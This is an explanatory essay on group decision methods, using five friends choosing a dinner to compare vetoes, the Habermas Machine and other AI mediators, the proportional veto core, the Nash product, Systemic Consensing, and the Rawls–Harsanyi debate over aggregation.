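The helper asks each member separately which dinners they could not accept, and why, and then removes every dinner that anyone named. Dev and Eli refuse Steakhouse, Ana, Ben and Chloe refuse Vegan, and Eli refuses Thai, which he rates 4. That leaves Pizza. If several dinners had remained, the group could have chosen among them by voting or adding up ratings, with much less at stake, because nobody could end up with a dinner they had refused.

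The friends didn't need to give reasons to settle on pizza, but reasons matter a lot when every option has been ruled out. In their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury describe two children who quarrel over an orange and finally cut it in half. One eats the fruit from her half and throws away the peel, while the other throws away the fruit and uses the peel to bake a cake. Each could have had twice as much of the part they wanted without depriving the other. A helper who had asked why they wanted the orange would have found this out before they cut it.

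The management theorist Mary Parker Follett described a similar case in the 1920s. Somebody in a small library room wanted the window open, and she wanted it shut because of the draught. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Neither had asked for this solution, and a helper could not have found it by comparing their ratings of "open" and "shut".

This works only when the interests behind the demands differ. If both children want juice, asking them why they want the orange won't produce a second orange. The helper can then try to bundle concessions. Suppose the friends are also seeing a film after dinner, and Eli cares more about the film than the others do. He might accept the Thai restaurant if he can choose the film. (Friends who eat together every week can also trade one evening against another, which is a matter for a later section.)

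Now suppose that the pizzeria is closed. Steakhouse, Thai and Vegan are left, and somebody refuses each of them. The helper asks Eli what is wrong with Thai food. If he had named the fish sauce, a call to the kitchen might have turned his 4 into a 6, but he doesn't like the flavours. Ana offers to pay for his meal, but he isn't short of money, so the offer doesn't change his mind. They aren't seeing a film, and nobody knows another restaurant that is still open. The method therefore finds no option that everyone accepts.

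This method selects nothing, even though Thai falls short by only one point for one person. Eli's 4 for Thai counts as a refusal just as much as Dev's 0 for Steakhouse, and it makes no difference that the other four friends all accept Thai. To get dinner, the group needs a method that can choose an option someone has refused.

Dong and colleagues give some idea of how often groups get stuck like this. In one of their datasets, people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. At least one answer was acceptable to everybody in 175 of 319 cases, or 55%. That share may be too high, because marking was optional and some people may not have marked answers they found unacceptable. No option had every participant's approval in any of nine surveys from political elections, or in any of 60 cases based on 301 people's priorities for kidney transplants,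 each with 100 possible recipients. Large groups are probably less likely to have an option that everyone accepts, although these datasets differ in much more than group size.

### Why let one person refuse?

If four friends overrule Eli about dinner, they owe him a justification, and from his point of view, being outnumbered is a weak one. They don't need a justification if they choose a dinner he accepts. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), bases an account of right and wrong on a related idea, that people should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject.

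Acceptance also gives each member a reason to go along with the result. Eli has said he can live with pizza, and he expects a tolerable evening. If the others outvote him and choose a steakhouse, he may go home, and nobody can make him stay. This reason matters most in groups that, like most groups of friends, cannot enforce their decisions.

But giving everyone a veto favours whoever likes the fallback. Suppose the friends will each eat at home if they can't agree, and Dev would rate that evening 8. He could accept pizza, which he rates 6, but he does better by claiming that he can't. Eli refuses Thai, so no option is left. Dev gets his evening at home, and the other four lose the pizza dinner that they all accept. The political scientist Douglas Rae made the general point in 1975 that a unanimity rule protects people from unwanted changes but doesn't help those whom the present arrangement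 already harms.

The group can weaken Dev's position by agreeing on a different fallback in advance, but every fallback favours somebody. If the friends decide to vote whenever the search fails, the steakhouse will win. Ana, Ben and Chloe, who rate steak 10 and pizza 6, then have a reason to call pizza unacceptable. The search is safest when nobody likes the fallback much, so a helper should ask how much each person likes it before offering anyone a veto.

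A veto also rewards stubbornness, because somebody who refuses everything except their favourite may get it from more flexible friends. Vetoes went badly in the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, where for more than a century any single deputy could end a session of parliament and void the laws it had passed, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so.

One reply is to ask anyone who objects for reasons and let the others question them. Scanlon uses the word "reasonably" for this purpose, so that a principle doesn't fail just because somebody rejects it. But if Eli's friends may decide that his reason isn't good enough, he no longer has a veto, and they need a way to decide when to overrule him.

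The group can instead limit how many options each member may veto. If Dev may veto only one dinner, he will probably veto Steakhouse, and then he can't block Pizza as well. In the early 1980s, the economist Hervé Moulin worked out how large these vetoes can be. According to Dong and colleagues, he showed that a group can guarantee a quarter of its members a veto over at most a quarter of the options, and likewise for any other fraction. If the vetoes were larger, members could together rule out every option.

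### When everybody agrees and nobody wants to go

In *The Abilene Paradox* (1974), the management scholar Jerry Harvey describes how his family of four drove 53 miles to a cafeteria in Abilene for dinner on a hot Texas afternoon. After they got home, they discovered that none of them had wanted to go. The man who suggested the trip had done so only because he thought the others might be bored, and they had agreed because everyone else seemed keen.

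A search for an option that everyone accepts can produce a *false consensus*, in which members say they accept an option when they don't. The method relies on members to object, and objecting is unpleasant. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors in the room had given the same wrong answer aloud. The participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. They repeated it much less often when they could write their answers in private.

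The helper should therefore collect refusals privately, before anyone has named a favourite, and then tell the group which dinners remain without saying who ruled out the others. This gives limited anonymity in a group of five, where everyone will suspect Eli if Thai disappears from the list. Asking for a rating as well as a yes or no helps, because a member who usually gives 8s but rates pizza a 5 may be giving in by accepting it.

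Privacy has a drawback too, because members who never hear each other's reasons can't change each other's minds. Human mediators often deal with this by talking to each side alone and then putting a proposal to everybody, a practice they call caucusing. Researchers have built AI systems that do something similar.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known of these systems comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. It helps a small group write a statement that all its members can endorse on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works in six steps:

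1. **Opinions.** Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. **Drafts.** A language model reads all the opinions and writes many different candidate statements for the group.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging by what that member wrote.
4. **A simulated election.** A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce several winning drafts.
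5. **A real election.** The members rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. **Critiques.** Each member privately writes what is wrong with the winner. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the earlier winner, and the members vote again. Finally they choose between the original statement and the revised one.

Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question. In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part. Both models were versions of Chinchilla with extra training on data from earlier rounds. Chinchilla was already an old language model in 2024.

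To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one randomly chosen member of each the mediator, who received training and a bonus for every statement that the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, about 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were ordinary participants, however, so the result doesn't show that the machine outperforms professionals. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

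The critiques helped. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. People might like a revision just because they worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 50 groups. Everybody wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that wasn't given them. Members ranked the statements based on the critiques above the others.

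The groups also became less divided, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The researchers subtracted the smaller camp's share of the group from the larger camp's, so a higher score means less division. If three members agree with a proposal and two disagree, the group scores 60 − 40 = 20 points, and if one of the two changes sides, it scores 80 − 20 = 60. Support for the majority position did increase, but the score rises whether people are persuaded or give in. Writing privately makes pressure less likely than in an open discussion, but each member still reads a statement presented as the view of the whole group.

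*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the first drafts gave the majority and the minority weight in proportion to their numbers, but that after the critiques the machine gave the minority more than its proportional weight. The essay also reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the members' endorsement. The accuracy of the predicted rankings therefore matters, and they may be less accurate for people who express themselves poorly or don't write standard English. When that happens, the simulated election in effect miscounts these people's votes, and they can't tell that it has.

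Endorsing a statement is also easier than accepting a decision. The five friends could all endorse "We want somewhere relaxed where each of us finds something to eat" and still not have chosen a place. The machine was designed to find wording, so it helps most where the group needs a text, such as a policy proposal or house rules. For a choice of dinner, its most useful parts are the private opinions and the round of critiques, in which Eli could have explained about the Thai food.

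### What a minority can block

The machine is designed to find statements that everyone can endorse, but its selection rule can choose one that only a bare majority prefers. In the published version, it drafts 16 statements, keeps the winner of a simulated election, and repeats this until it has four for the members to rank. At both stages it uses the Schulze rule, which compares the drafts in pairs and picks the one that a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one. The Schulze rule would pick Steakhouse from the friends' four dinners, although Dev and Eli refuse it.

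In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues argued in 2026 that the Schulze rule, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose among drafts, is the wrong rule for finding common ground. They accept that minorities influenced the statements in the experiments on average, but they want a guarantee that holds for every group. The machine's designers chose the rule partly because it prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, and Chooi and colleagues show how that can backfire. Suppose 99 of 100 drafts are neutral and more or less interchangeable, and one insults a minority. If a slight majority likes the insulting draft best, it wins, however many neutral drafts there are.

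They propose a guarantee that Moulin introduced, the *proportional veto core*. The larger a coalition is, the fewer better alternatives it has to point to in order to block something. Suppose a group has *n* members and *m* alternatives. A coalition of *t* members can block an alternative *a* if they all prefer the same *s* alternatives to *a*, and

*s*/*m* > 1 − *t*/*n*.

The core consists of the alternatives that no coalition can block. A coalition of 30%, such as three people out of ten, can block a statement if more than 70% of all the statements are ones that all three prefer to it. With 100 statements, they need at least 71. A coalition of 60% would need more than 40%, or at least 41 statements. In the example with the insult, any group larger than 1% of the members can block the insulting draft if they all prefer the 99 neutral ones to it.

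Under the formula, one of the five friends alone can never block any of the four dinners. Two friends can block a dinner if they both prefer all three of the others. Three friends can block a dinner if they all prefer the same two dinners to it, and four friends need only one that they all prefer.

| Dinner | Who can block it | Who can block it if nobody may help block a dinner they accept |
|---|---|---|
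| Steakhouse | Dev and Eli, who prefer the other three | Dev and Eli |
| Thai | Nobody | Nobody |
| Pizza | Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, who prefer Thai | Nobody |
| Vegan | Ana, Ben and Chloe, who prefer the other three | Ana, Ben and Chloe |

The middle column protects Dev and Eli from the steakhouse, as intended. But it also removes Pizza, the only dinner that everyone accepts, and leaves only Thai, which Eli refuses. The core uses only rankings, so four people's preference for Thai counts as an objection to pizza. Dong and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which almost everybody approves of almost every option and the core consists of one option that nobody approves of. Their remedy, the restriction in the last column, keeps both Thai and Pizza. They also consider a further condition, under which options that everyone accepts displace all others, which leaves only Pizza.

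The restricted version blocks an option only when the people who object to it also agree on a better one, so an option can survive many objections if the objectors prefer different alternatives. In 52 of the 319 cases with AI-written answers, it allowed an answer that fewer than half the people accepted. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a variant that also requires approval by at least half of the group.

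With the pizzeria closed, both versions leave only Thai. Dev and Eli can still block Steakhouse, and Ana, Ben and Chloe can still block Vegan, but Eli can't block Thai alone. Giving larger coalitions more veto power therefore lets the group choose a dinner, which it couldn't do when every member had a veto, but it has to overrule Eli.

The result also depends on who writes the list. If someone adds a second steakhouse that Dev and Eli dislike as much as the first, they prefer three of the five dinners to either steakhouse. That is exactly 60%, and the rule requires more than 60%, so they lose their veto. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the alternatives has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. This matters for a helper, because a search for "restaurants nearby" may return many steakhouses.

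When a language model can write endless statements, nobody can rank them all. Chooi and colleagues draw a random sample of statements, pick a random person, and remove the statement that person likes least. They repeat this with newly drawn people until one statement remains. In the friends' table, they might draw Ana, who strikes Vegan, then Dev, who strikes Steakhouse, then Ben, who strikes Pizza, and Thai would win. Because sampling adds uncertainty, they relax the condition for blocking to *s*/*m* > 1 − *t*/*n* + *ε*, where *ε* is a small margin. They prove that the number of statements needed grows roughly with 1/*ε*² and does not depend on the number of people, so in principle the method could work for a country as well as a club.

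The researchers tested several rules on simulated voters. A language model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each of them on six political topics, and ranked all the statements from each person's point of view. Each rule had access to only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers then calculated how large *ε* had to be before no coalition in the full set could block the rule's choice. On abortion, the average *ε* was 0.0008 for a veto procedure, 0.0108 for the Schulze rule, and 0.0865 for choosing the statement with the most first places. Picking a statement at random did better than that last rule, at 0.0609.

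These figures support the criticism, but the effect is small. An *ε* of 0.0108 means that ignoring about one person in a hundred would remove the objection, so the Schulze rule seldom did a minority much harm in these simulations. A bad case is still possible, which is a reason to prefer a rule with a guarantee when the stakes are high.

Chooi and colleagues also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement. Its statements did well with a mixed population but worse when all the simulated voters were conservatives. For that group, its statements on abortion needed an average *ε* of 0.2775 when the model was given only the topic, and 0.1065 when it was also given descriptions of 20 voters. The veto procedure needed 0.0013. The model seems to have written for the general public rather than for the group it was serving. An assistant that suggests a compromise to five friends could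 make the same mistake by proposing what the public generally likes.

### Compromises that win a majority

Briman and colleagues build agreement from the bottom up. They treat opinions as points in a space, where a shorter distance means a closer match. Each person starts as a coalition of one. A mediator picks two nearby coalitions and proposes a compromise between them, closer to the larger one. If a coalition of three wants to hold a picnic at kilometre 0 of a road and one person wants it at kilometre 8, the mediator would propose kilometre 2. Each member then decides whether to join the new coalition, usually by checking whether the proposal is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. The process ends when one coalition contains a majority.

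The same steps work for text. A program turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers that represents its meaning. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, writes ten sentences that combine the two coalitions' positions, and the mediator proposes the one whose numbers are closest to the weighted average of those positions. In simulations about responses to global warming, this method took about five rounds on average to produce a majority. It took 7.5 rounds with one draft instead of ten, and about 42 with random sentences. Much of the benefit therefore comes from writing several drafts and choosing carefully between them.

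No real people took part. The mediator knows every member's ideal, and the simulated members judge a sentence only by how closely its numbers match those of their own ideal sentence. Real people might judge differently, because sentence encoders can give similar numbers to "we should tax carbon" and "we should not tax carbon". Some runs did not reach a majority within 10,000 rounds when members followed the acceptance rule strictly and could leave a coalition only if enough of its other members approved of the proposal.

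The stopping point matters more to someone who is looking for unanimity. In Briman and colleagues' small example, the ideals of A, B and C lie at distances 9, 6 and 8 from the status quo. The mediator offers B and C a compromise at distance 1 from each of their ideals. Both accept, and because two out of three is a majority, the process stops before anyone asks A. A's ideal is 3 from B's and 5 from C's, so the compromise is exactly 4 from A's ideal. That is much closer than the status quo, so A would also have accepted, making the agreement unanimous. The model allows a higher stopping point, up to full consensus, and a helper who wants everyone's acceptance should use it.

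### Facilitators in groups of three

Language models can also join the conversation. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run in November 2025, in which groups of three divided donations among charities. In each of three rounds, members proposed a split between three charities on their own, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and then each proposed a final split. The researchers donated $7,200 in line with the results, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed more closely.

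The first experiment, with 204 people in 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The second, with 675 people in 225 groups, used only Gemini. Each group had three rounds in random order: one with a facilitator that summarized the discussion, one with a facilitator that looked for typical problems such as premature agreement, and one with no facilitator.

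Neither kind of facilitator significantly increased agreement over the rounds without one. There was little room for improvement, since the median group scored 100 out of 100 after its discussion. The payment scheme may have contributed to these high scores, because it gave members a reason to report the same split whether or not they were convinced. The experiment therefore can't show whether members accepted the split or gave in. It also doesn't contradict the results of the Habermas Machine, whose users had longer to discuss questions that divided them more.

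The facilitators did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. Groups with Gemini in the first experiment gave more to an animal-welfare charity than unfacilitated groups did, but the first experiment had no unfacilitated rounds, so this comparison is between two different samples. The researchers treat all these shifts as exploratory.

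From the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think members gained influence when the facilitator repeated their suggestions. The facilitators often repeated a split that one member had suggested, even an unusual one. One person's idea looked like a formal proposal once the facilitator had restated it with exact numbers, and the others bargained from there. If that is right, a facilitator can favour somebody by choosing what to repeat, without holding any view about the charities. The experiments didn't test this explanation separately.

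Most participants liked having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion, because participation did not become more equal. The variance in the number of messages per member was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarizing one and 2.14 with the other facilitator. Members also wrote slightly fewer messages, 14 per round instead of 15. But "illusion" may be too strong a word, because a quiet member whose single remark appears in the summary has been heard, even if they write no more than before. Message counts don't show whether that remark influenced the decision.

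People who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer the rounds without a facilitator. Those who did prefer them mostly said that their group already agreed, and some complained that the AI interrupted them. The five friends might feel the same way while the pizzeria is open. If they do want help, the assistant should collect everyone's refusals first and then name every dinner that nobody refused, because a message that begins "Ben suggests the steakhouse" gives Ben's idea an advantage.

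## Choosing the option that leaves people least dissatisfied

With the pizzeria closed, every remaining dinner has at least one friend who refuses it, but the group still has to pick one. They could pick the dinner that leaves them least dissatisfied. Suppose a member's dissatisfaction is 10 minus their rating. Thai food then gives Ana, Ben and Chloe a dissatisfaction of 3 each, Dev 0 and Eli 6.

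The helper has to turn these five numbers into one. It can add them up, which gives 15. It can look only at the most dissatisfied member, which gives Eli's 6. Or it can count everyone but give more weight to the more dissatisfied members. All three methods lead to Thai when the pizzeria is closed, but they don't all lead to the same choice when it is open.

### Sum, minimum and product

The highest-total rule minimizes the sum of everyone's dissatisfaction, and the least-misery rule minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied member. The *Nash product* lies between them. It multiplies the members' gains over the fallback, and the option with the largest product wins. In the table, *r*ᵢ(*a*) is member *i*'s rating of dinner *a*, and *d*ᵢ is their rating of the fallback, which is 0 for everyone here.

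| Rule | Maximizes | Steakhouse | Thai | Pizza | Vegan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Σᵢ *r*ᵢ(*a*) | 31 | **35** | 30 | 22 |
| Least misery | minᵢ *r*ᵢ(*a*) | 0 | 4 | **6** | 2 |
| Nash product | Πᵢ (*r*ᵢ(*a*) − *d*ᵢ) | 0 | **13,720** | 7,776 | 600 |

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed maximizing the product of the gains when two people are bargaining and get only their fallback if they fail to agree. Under his rule, doubling one member's gain counts as much as doubling another's. Raising Eli's rating from 1 to 2 doubles the product, and so does raising Ana's from 5 to 10, so one point for Eli can count as much as five for Ana. A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so Dev's 0 eliminates the steakhouse and would do so even if the other four all rated it 10.

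The product is only one of many rules between the sum and the minimum. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe a family of rules from the work of Hervé Moulin, with a number α for how strongly a rule resists inequality. If *g*ᵢ is member *i*'s gain, each rule in the family maximizes

Σᵢ *g*ᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α),

or Σᵢ log *g*ᵢ when α is 1. Setting α to 0 gives the sum, setting it to 1 gives the product, and as α grows without limit the rule approaches the minimum. For the five friends, Thai still wins at α = 3 and Pizza wins at α = 4. So a helper who wants "a balance" between the total and the worst-off member still has to decide where the balance lies, and the dinner can depend on it.

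The product has an advantage over the other two rules because it doesn't require the helper to compare Dev's points with Ana's. Thai's lead in total ratings depends on taking Dev's points at face value. Under the product, correcting Dev's scale multiplies every dinner's result by the same number, so the order stays the same. If Eli rates everything three points too low, including the fallback, his gains don't change. The helper still needs to know what each person would do if the group reached no decision, and how much they would like it.

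### If Eli can cook

Suppose Eli is a good cook and rates an evening at home 3, while the others still rate theirs 0. His gain from Thai food falls from 4 to 1, and his gain from pizza falls from 6 to 3. The product for Thai is now 7 × 7 × 7 × 10 × 1 = 3,430, and the product for pizza is 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 3 = 3,888, so pizza wins even though nobody has changed their rating of any restaurant.

Whether this is fair depends on what the rule is for. Eli can stay at home, so he has less reason to accept a dinner he dislikes, and a group that wants him to come has to offer him more. But this gives him an advantage over someone who can't cook and so has a worse alternative. Rawls objected to this kind of result in political life. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes his denial that "to persons according to their threat advantage" could be a basis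 of political justice. Friends might well object to Eli's advantage too. The helper could then use one fallback rating for everyone, but that gives up part of the protection against people using the rating scale differently.

Multiplying the gains can also favor an option that leaves two people worse off than their fallback. If all five friends rated an evening at home 4, the gains for the steakhouse would be 6, 6, 6, −4 and −3. The two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so the product is 2,592, far above pizza's 32, even though Dev and Eli would both prefer to stay at home. The helper therefore has to remove every option that leaves someone below their fallback before multiplying. That leaves Thai and pizza, and pizza wins because Thai gives Eli no gain, which makes its product zero.

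### Adding up resistance

In Systemic Consensing, an Austrian method developed by Erich Visotschnig and Siegfried Schrotta, members rate how strongly they object to each proposal instead of how much they want it. *Nicht über unsere Köpfe* (Visotschnig, 2018) gives the example of four friends choosing between four restaurants for dinner. Each friend gives every restaurant between 0 points, for no objection, and 10, for unacceptable, and the restaurant with the fewest total points wins.

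| Restaurant | Rainer | Aaron | Xaver | Volker | Total resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Greek | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Italian | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Styrian | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 16 |

In a vote for favourites, the Greek restaurant had won with two votes, although Rainer has gallbladder trouble and can't tolerate the food. Nobody had voted for the Italian restaurant.

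If resistance is 10 minus the rating, the total resistance to an option among *n* members is 10*n* − Σᵢ *r*ᵢ(*a*), so choosing the option with the least resistance is the same as applying the highest-total rule. The five friends' resistance would be 19 for Steakhouse, 15 for Thai, 20 for Pizza and 28 for Vegan. Visotschnig writes that the winning proposal causes the least dissatisfaction in the group and comes closest to consensus. That is true of the total dissatisfaction, but one person may bear all of it. A proposal that one of five members finds unacceptable and the others don't mind has 10 points of resistance, so it beats a proposal to which all five object mildly, with 3 points each and 15 in total.

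People may not answer a question about resistance by subtracting their rating from 10, though. Aaron voted for the Greek restaurant, but he gives both it and the Italian one a resistance of 0, so the scores don't record his preference. Suppose the five friends do the same, giving 0 to every dinner they accept and 2 points of resistance for each point by which their rating falls below 5. Steakhouse then gets 18, Thai 2, Pizza 0 and Vegan 16, so Pizza wins instead of Thai. The helper still adds up scores, but asking about resistance leaves out how much four of the friends prefer Thai.

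Visotschnig expects readers to object that this produces lukewarm solutions, and answers that people resist proposals that don't solve their problem. That is a good answer when a proposal fails, but it is less convincing for dinner, where pizza is an adequate meal for all five friends and four of them would still enjoy Thai food more.

The method has two features that would improve any way of adding up ratings. One is that its users include "everything stays as it is" in the list of options. Visotschnig describes a university language institute whose 36 teachers had seven plans for reorganizing their courses. The leading plan got nine votes, and a runoff against the next one ended with 12 votes to 10 and 14 abstentions. When the teachers instead scored their resistance to each option, changing nothing had the third-lowest score, at 38.7% of the maximum. Both runoff plans met more resistance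 than that, and the two plans that met less had received only five and four votes in the first vote. The institute reported a week later that the mood was harmonious again, but Visotschnig is one of the method's inventors, and he doesn't know which plan the institute adopted.

The other feature is a check on the winner. wb-web's *Systemisches Konsensieren* (2015), a practice sheet for adult educators, advises the group to talk again if anyone gives the winning option 5 or more points of resistance. The group should ask what that person would need to object less, though the sheet adds that sometimes it is enough for the others to notice the objection. If resistance is 10 minus the rating, Thai wins even though Eli gives it 6 points, so the friends would have to talk to him before they leave.

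### Not knowing which friend you will be

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls disagreed about whether to add up people's welfare or protect whoever has least. Both used the veil of ignorance. In the friends' case, someone behind the veil would choose the dinner without knowing which of the five friends they will be.

Harsanyi's argument for adding up has four premises:

1. A choice is impartial if the person who makes it doesn't know which member they will turn out to be.
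2. That person should assume an equal chance, 1/*n*, of being each of the *n* members.
3. A rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together.
4. It is possible to measure different people's satisfaction on one scale.

The person should therefore choose the option with the highest average, (1/*n*) Σᵢ *r*ᵢ(*a*). The friends' averages are 7 for Thai, 6.2 for Steakhouse, 6 for Pizza and 4.4 for Vegan. In a group of fixed size, the option with the highest average also has the highest total.

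Rawls accepted the veil but denied that people behind it could assign a probability to each position. They know nothing about their society that would tell them how likely they are to end up poor, and he thought it reckless to assume that all positions are equally likely. Without probabilities, they can't calculate expected utility. He added that they are choosing once, for their whole lives, that some positions could be intolerable, and that they care relatively little about gains above a decent minimum. He thought it reasonable in those circumstances to compare options by their worst outcomes, a rule called *maximin*. This rule leads to his difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

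Rawls's rule also needs less information about satisfaction, which Gray lists in its favour in *Harsanyi and Rawls*. The helper has to know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. Gray's lecture uses the *leximin* version, which compares the worst-off people first, then the next-worst-off if they tie. This would break the least-misery rule's tie between the two Thai restaurants, because the comparison continues until it reaches Dev, who prefers the nearer one.

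In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that Rawls offered no viable alternative to utilitarian morality. He imagined somebody with a tedious job in New York and an offer of a much better one in Chicago, which they can take only if they fly there. Because the plane might crash, someone following maximin would stay in New York, however unlikely the crash.

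Decision theory can't settle all of the disagreement. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two models represent different moral ideals. Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances reflects impersonality, the idea that it doesn't matter whose satisfaction it is. Rawls's refusal to use probabilities reflects autonomy and reciprocity between people who each have their own life. On this reading, someone who already thinks Dev's pleasure can't make up for Eli's bad evening has no reason to accept Harsanyi's premise of equal chances.

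Philosophers are still looking for positions between the two. Lara Buchak keeps a version of the equal-chance assumption but gives more weight to people who are worse off. If the weights run from 5 for the worst-off friend down to 1 for the best-off, Thai scores 93 and Pizza 90. Weithman argues in *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that Buchak's equal-chance assumption is untenable and that her theory fails when applied to Rawls's question.

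That question was about the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. The friends are choosing for one evening, and the worst outcome is a disappointing meal. They also know there are five of them, so it is natural to assume an equal chance of being each one. Rawls compared people's shares of things like income and opportunity, not how satisfied they feel. His reasons would carry more weight if one of the restaurants could put Eli in hospital, but here they give little support to the least-misery rule. A helper who recommends pizza needs a different argument, such as that these friends would rather all have a decent evening than have Eli sit through a poor one.

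In the 1980s, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey gave groups a similar choice by asking members to agree on a rule for distributing income before they knew which income they would get. Most groups chose to maximize the average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and hardly any chose to maximize the lowest income. A helper can apply the same rule by removing every dinner that anyone rates below a floor and then choosing the one with the highest total rating. The group gets Thai if the floor is 3 and pizza if it is 5.

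### Where each rule goes wrong

Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* contains the best-known example used against adding up benefits and harms across people. After an accident in a television station's transmitter room, Jones is in extreme pain from an electrical current. The engineers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. If the viewers' pleasure is added up, a large enough audience outweighs an hour of Jones's agony. Most people think the station should stop the broadcast, however many are watching.

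Someone who defends choosing by the total can reply that agony is far worse than people suppose, but a large enough number of viewers would still outweigh it. Ratings from 0 to 10 make the problem worse because they can't record anything that bad. Eli has to give the same 0 to a restaurant that bores him and to one that would make him ill. The helper should remove dangerous options before it adds up the ratings.

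The least-misery rule has the opposite fault. Suppose 1,000 people are choosing between two venues. 999 of them would rate the first venue 10 and one would rate it 4, while everyone would rate the second venue 5. The rule picks the second venue, so 999 people each lose 5 points and one person gains 1. In a group that large, each venue is also likely to get a 0 from at least one person, and if every venue does, they all tie.

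Rawls wrote in 1974 that he didn't intend maximin for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi found it hard to believe that basic moral principles could depend on how many people were involved. A helper who uses the least-misery rule for a dinner is applying maximin to the kind of decision Rawls excluded, so his reply doesn't defend that use.

The product handles those two venues better and chooses the first one. It goes wrong when somebody's gain is exactly 0. Suppose the first venue is worth 10 points more than staying at home to 999 people and no more than staying at home to the last person. The second is worth one point more to everybody. The first has a product of 0 and the second a product of 1, so the rule gives nearly everyone an evening that is barely worth leaving the house for. The person whose 0 decided this would have lost nothing at the first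 venue. (A member who knows how the rule works can of course report a 0 on purpose.)

### What people call the best compromise

Scanlon's case and the example of the two venues rely on intuitions that readers may not share. Moore, Choi and Levine's study is useful because it collected answers from more people and used computer-generated cases.

The participants, all adults in the United States, imagined that a local health department wanted their opinion on three proposals. Each proposal would affect three groups of residents of equal size. Depending on the version, it would shorten their waiting or travelling time, lower the cost of a medical visit, or lengthen their lives. The participants had to say which proposal was the "best compromise".

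In the main set of cases, each group gained 1, 51 or 101 units from a proposal. Moore and colleagues went through 19,657 combinations of three proposals and found 162 in which the proposal with the largest sum of gains was not the one with the largest product. In their published example, one proposal cuts the price of a visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another cuts it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum (203 versus 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 versus 10,201).

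Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart, a three-dimensional chart, or both. The bar chart showed each proposal's total as an area, which favours the sum. The three-dimensional chart, which participants could rotate on the screen, showed each proposal as a box with one side for each group, so the volume of the box was the product.

Without charts, people chose the product rule's option in 116 of 216 responses, the sum rule's in 37, and a proposal that neither rule recommends in the other 63. With charts, they chose the product rule's option in 145 to 165 responses and the sum rule's in 24 to 38, depending on the chart. The bar chart therefore didn't persuade people to prefer the sum rule.

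The result without charts is weaker than it looks, because many participants seem to have found the numbers hard to follow. In control cases, where the same proposal is best by both sum and product, participants chose it in only 56 of 132 responses. Guessing would have produced 44. With charts, the number rose to between 85 and 100.

Choosing the option with the larger product also doesn't prove that participants were judging by the product. When the only possible gains are 1, 51 and 101 and the groups are the same size, the product and the sum strictly disagree about only one kind of pair: 101, 101 and 1 against 51, 51 and 51. The product always favors the perfectly equal option, as does the least-misery rule, so a participant who liked equal shares and never thought of multiplying would have given the same answers. Moore and colleagues partly address this by also using random gains between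 1 and 101, where they found the same trend. They also report that participants preferred the product to the least-misery rule when the two disagreed, and to sums with a penalty for inequality.

The starting point matters here, as it does for Eli's cooking. The researchers multiplied only the gains from the proposals, and a gain of 1 is close to nothing on a scale up to 101. Suppose all three groups were also certain to get a separate $50 reduction, and somebody counted it as part of their gains. The groups' totals would be 151, 151 and 51 under one proposal and 101 each under the other. The products would be 1,162,851 and 1,030,301, so the first proposal would have the higher product as well as the higher sum.

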